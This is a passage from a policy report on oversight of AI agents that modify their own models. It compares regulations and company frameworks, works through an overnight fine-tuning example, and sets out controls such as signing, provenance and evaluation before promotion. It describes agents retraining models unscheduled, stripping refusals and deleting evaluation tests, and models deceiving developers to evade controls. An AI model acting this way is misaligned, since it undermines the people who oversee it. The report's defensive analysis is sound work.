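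The EU also has a voluntary code of practice, whose safety chapter is for providers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in models trained with more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). The code lists the ability to self-improve or to "modify its own implementation environment", which seems to include a scaffold, among the capabilities that can create such risk. It also lists self-improvement as one way people could lose control of a model.

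These entries specify what a provider should examine but not when. Under the code, signatories should set their own trigger points for lighter tests, and its examples include changes in a model's affordances, meaning the tools and access it has. That is closer to a scaffold trigger than anything in the three company frameworks. But a signatory that chose only training milestones could miss a new scaffold.

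California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Developers with annual revenue above \$500 million must also explain how they decide which modifications are substantial, so in practice these companies decide when a modified model needs a new report.

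SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. These include "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights, but only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, even if no one is hurt, when the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

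The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 defined incidents more broadly. It covered the "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of weights, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. It did not list modification. Amendments in 2026 brought the act much closer to SB 53, though developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

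### One overnight fine-tuning job

Suppose the bug-fixing company runs its agent on an open-weight model with 30 billion weights, whose developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. One night the agent, asked to fix some wrong answers, fine-tunes the model for eight hours on eight H100s. The server loads the new checkpoint in the morning.

A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per weight per token, so the original training took about

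$$6 \times (3 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 2.7 \times 10^{24}$$

operations. At a realistic $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second for each GPU, the overnight job took

$$8 \times (4 \times 10^{14}) \times 28{,}800 \approx 9.2 \times 10^{19}$$

This job uses about 0.003% of the original model's training compute. To reach the EU's one-third mark, the agent would have to repeat it every night for almost 27 years, even if all the runs counted as one modification. But compute can be a very poor guide to what a change does, because a job of this size can be enough to remove a refusal or teach the model a customer's account number.

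The other rules don't apply to this operator either. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies, and a company that only runs an open model has no reason to be among them. The list, which cites 2025 versions of those policies, also omits Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of the best-known developers of open models. The model in this example is too small for SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Even if it were larger, training someone else's model for one more night wouldn't make the company a frontier developer in California.

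The result changes if the same job happens inside a company that the rules do cover.

| Rule | The bug-fixing company | A developer the rule covers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Doesn't apply | A public model appears in the next Risk Report; an internal one may not |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Doesn't apply | May check the new checkpoint, mainly for gains in capability |
| OpenAI's framework | Doesn't apply | Probably no new assessment unless capability rises unexpectedly |
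| EU one-third rule | Far below the mark | Adds nothing, since the developer is already the provider |
| EU code of practice | Doesn't apply | Depends on the trigger points the developer chose |
| SB 53 | Doesn't apply | New disclosure if the developer considers the change substantial; incident report only in narrow cases |
| RAISE Act | Doesn't apply | Similar to SB 53, from January 2027 |

Google DeepMind's check comes soonest after the job, but it is designed to detect increases in capability. A model that has stopped refusing a type of request might have the same benchmark scores as before. The incident rules would probably not apply, since nobody was hurt and the agent deceived no one. The change might not count as "unauthorized" if the agent used access the company had given it.

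A trigger also works only if someone knows that the event has happened. A check that follows each post-training run assumes that staff know about the run, but an agent may start a job overnight that nobody scheduled. Continuous monitoring avoids this problem. Since August, OpenAI has required it for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors.

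But this system looks for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards, and a fine-tuning job that fixes a ticket may not resemble any of these. Outside assessors might ask about such jobs. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire had begun to evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

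Anthropic has a plan better suited to catching the overnight job. It aims to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for security threats, worrying behaviour by staff or models, and training that conflicts with its published principles for Claude. This search could find the job without a release or a report to trigger it, if the logs include jobs started by agents. Anthropic describes the goals in its safety roadmap as public targets rather than hard commitments.

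## Controls at the points where one level affects another

No framework or law requires the bug-fixing company to assess its overnight fine-tuning job, but controls that software engineers already use could have stopped the job or caught its result. Each control interrupts a particular step between an agent's edit and the model that users get.

In Irregular's experiment, the agent could both train a model and deploy it. Irregular recommends controls on whether a task's scope includes changing the model, and on how the company evaluates and approves the result. In practice, this means granting authority to train separately from authority to deploy. An agent that can only train may produce bad checkpoints without affecting users. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) notes that the team that trains a foundation model generally isn't the team that deploys it. An agent with access to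 both teams' systems removes that separation unless permissions enforce it.

In the experiment, Irregular's agents were less likely to propose fine-tuning when they had a clear fix at the application level. This suggests that a company could reduce how often agents try to change the model by making the application's prompt and code easy to find and edit. The measure would take little effort, but it wouldn't stop an agent that still tried to change the model.

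| Control | What it stops | What it leaves open | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate identity and approval for training jobs | The agent starts a fine-tuning job alone | Bad code or data in an approved job; direct edits to weights | A wait before each job |
| Read-only weights | The agent overwrites a checkpoint | The server loads an edited copy or another model | Almost none |
| Signed checkpoints | The server loads weights nobody approved | Faults from before the signing | Minutes per checkpoint |
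| Records of origin | The company promotes a model trained with unreviewed code | Harmful effects of reviewed code | Large setup, then little |
| Review of training code and reward functions | Bad edits that a reader can recognise | Agent sessions in the training data; effects nobody predicts | Staff time for every edit |
| Excluding or labelling agent sessions | Habits spread through sessions, if the company acts on the labels | The agent's code and published text | No wait, but perhaps less data |
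| Evaluation before promotion | Any change that the tests detect | Changes the tests don't measure | Hours or days per checkpoint |
| Different checkpoints for the agent and the application | A repair to the application changes the agent | The application's users still get the new model | No wait, but more hardware |

### Training jobs and weights

The company can run training jobs under an account that the agent can't use. The agent can then request a job, but someone else has to start it. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls*, guidance from a US research organisation, recommends that only authorised users be able to start or modify training.

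If an approval covers only a job's name, the agent can still change what the job runs. For example, an engineer approves a job at two o'clock, the agent edits the cleaning tool at six, and the job runs at midnight with a valid approval but with code the engineer never saw. To prevent this, the approval has to specify exact versions of the code, settings and data, and the job must not run with any others. The company can avoid some of the delay by letting the agent run small experiments in a separate workspace whose checkpoints the server can't load.

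The weights are easy to make read-only, since ordinary use of a model doesn't change them. But the agent could still edit a copy and point the server to it, so the settings that select the model and its adapters need to be read-only too. An agent that reaches its model through a server doesn't need read access to the weights file, and without that access it can't make the copy. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* goes further and recommends encrypting weights and keeping them on secure servers rather than local devices.

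Signing protects against edited copies of a model wherever they are. Software computes a hash, a short number that will almost certainly change if anyone alters even one weight, and the approver signs it with a secret key. The server recomputes the hash, checks the signature and refuses a file that fails. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, announced software that can sign models of any size and format. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the check can also require that a particular person or program signed the model, with a login service confirming that identity. Google (2025) argues that models need such checks because nobody can inspect the weights directly.

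A valid signature doesn't show that a checkpoint is any good. The cleaning tool does its damage during training, so the company would sign the damaged model as usual. Signatures also stay valid on old checkpoints, so an agent that switched its setting to last year's model would pass the check. To stop that, the server needs a list of the checkpoints it may load for each service.

### What went into a checkpoint

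To catch an unreviewed version of the cleaning tool, the promotion script needs a record of which code produced the checkpoint. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a specification for signed records of how software was built and from what. Google (2023) proposed extending these records to models, to cover attacks that signing the model alone misses, such as a compromised training process. If the record lists the cleaning tool's version, the script can reject a checkpoint trained with a version that nobody reviewed. If a version turns out to be faulty, the company can also look up every model that used it.

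The training job runs code that the agent may have edited, so the job shouldn't hold the key that signs its own record. At Level 3, SLSA's *Build* requires that build steps can't access the signing key and that one run can't influence another. It warns that reaching this level usually requires significant changes to existing platforms.

Tools for models seem less mature. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) built Atlas, a prototype that uses trusted hardware and transparency logs to trace a model from training to deployment. The Coalition for Secure AI describes its guidance, *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), as building "towards" tamper-proof records. Sharif writes in a draft proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force that no production system signs each answer to show which model version gave it. A company worried about an agent switching models would therefore have to keep its own log.

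### Reviewing code and labelling data

The US standards agency NIST recommends in *NIST SP 800-218A* secure storage for pipelines and reward models as well as weights. A review has to cover every file the training job imports, including files in other teams' repositories. Otherwise the model team could review its own code carefully and still miss the cleaning tool.

Reviewers can also be too trusting. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, who applied methods from aviation and nuclear safety to a generic AI developer based on public information about Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. An agent typically submits its code with an explanation, and reviewers tend to accept the stated intent. The agent's blind spots can also end up in the tests it writes, which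 later reviewers use to judge what is normal.

A company could show reviewers the edit before the explanation for it. Monitoring results can arrive after the code has merged, so the company could also make the training job wait for them. A late warning would then still come before the edit affected any weights.

Code review doesn't cover agent sessions in the training data. Excluding all of them would keep out even traits that someone reading the sessions can't see, but the company would lose examples of the work it wants the model to do. It could instead keep the sessions and label them, with the logging system, not the agent, recording which scaffold and checkpoint produced each one. The company can then limit the share from any one scaffold, or remove a faulty scaffold's sessions and retrain. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* takes a method for detecting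 tampering in media files and applies it to datasets. This could help protect the labels.

A complete ban on training on the agent's sessions still leaves a gap if the company trains on its own repository, because the repository contains the agent's code.

### Different checkpoints for the agent and the application

If Irregular's coding agent had run on a different checkpoint from the query application, its repair would not have changed its own model. The company would still have had a working agent to fix a botched update. Keeping two copies of a model with 30 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes 120 GB of GPU memory instead of 60 GB, which in practice means a second H100. The company would also have to avoid synchronising the copies automatically, since the next synchronisation would pass the change to the agent.

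### One evaluation for both routes

In the invented example, Route A (code that the agent edited) had a probability of 0.10 and Route B (the agent's sessions) 0.04, or 0.136 for at least one if they are independent. A review that stops 90% of Route A lowers this total to

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)(1 - 0.04) \approx 0.050$$

Even a perfect review of the code would leave the 0.04 from Route B. An evaluation of every new checkpoint that stops 90% of both routes lowers the total to

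$$1 - (1 - 0.01)(1 - 0.004) \approx 0.014$$

Over four such quarters, the chance falls from 44% to about 18% with the review and 5.5% with the evaluation.

The evaluation is more effective than the review because both routes have to pass through promotion. It tests the finished model, so it can catch a change even if nobody knows how the change got in. To match the review, it would need to stop only about 64% of the changes arriving by each route. Using both would bring the total to about 0.005 if they failed independently. That is optimistic, because an edit subtle enough to get past a reviewer may also be hard to detect in a test.

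All of this assumes that the agent can't edit the evaluation. At the bug-fixing company the agent can edit it, so one session could both damage the model and delete the test that would have detected it. RAND recommends protecting evaluation processes as well as training environments. For this company, that means moving the tests, the pass mark and the promotion script to an account the agent can't use.

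If the evaluation's tests cover only half of the harmful changes and catch 90% of those, the total is 0.076, which is worse than with the review alone. The tests therefore have to cover behavior that the update wasn't supposed to change, such as the refusal that Irregular's updated model lost. The company could also plant fake account numbers in its logs and check whether each new checkpoint can reproduce them.

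### The objection from speed

Approvals slow down research that was automated so that it could continue without waiting for people. They can also become routine. An engineer who has approved 200 harmless requests may not read the next one closely. According to Help Net Security, the Oxford and SaferAI researchers describe a similar drift, in which permission exceptions accumulate and companies trim monitoring rules that have never caught anything.

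This is a strong objection to approving every edit, but promotions are far rarer than edits. MiniMax's M2.7 model made over 100 rounds of edits in one experiment, while people step into the company's wider research workflow only for critical decisions, The Decoder reports. Suppose agents make 1,000 edits a week to a company's training code, and the company promotes one checkpoint a month. At 15 minutes each, reviewing the edits would take 250 hours a week, the full-time work of about six engineers. If one engineer spent two days reviewing each checkpoint, that would take 16 hours a month. Fan and colleagues, whose model edited its own weights, ask for a person to approve every self-made model, The Rio Times reports. For this company, that would mean 12 approvals a year.

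A monthly check makes faults harder to trace. If a checkpoint fails after 4,000 edits, the company could train a model with half of them, see whether the fault remains, and keep halving the set of edits that might have caused it. Finding one bad edit would take about 12 training runs, and a fault caused by two edits together could take more. It probably makes sense to review edits to reward functions, graders and data filters as they come in, and rely on the monthly check for the rest.

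The argument that promotions are rare is much weaker for products that retrain daily. Cursor's cycle takes about five hours, so a two-day evaluation there would finish after nine newer checkpoints had come out. Such a product has to rely mostly on automatic tests, with people approving the tests rather than each model. Small losses can also add up. If each checkpoint is allowed to score half a point below the one before, 30 checkpoints could lose 15 points without any failing. Also comparing each checkpoint with a fixed older one would catch this, at least for abilities that the tests measure.

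Fast retraining also makes it more important that someone can withdraw a model quickly. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers found a named role that can approve a model for temporary use before its audit is finished, but they found no publicly named role responsible for withdrawing the model.

Some future systems may not have a promotion step. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* explains that an evaluation stays valid until the next discrete update, and that a model that learns while serving users has no clear boundary between training and deployment. A company could restore the boundary by collecting the updates and releasing them together once a week, after an evaluation. This would delay the model's adaptation to its users by a few days.
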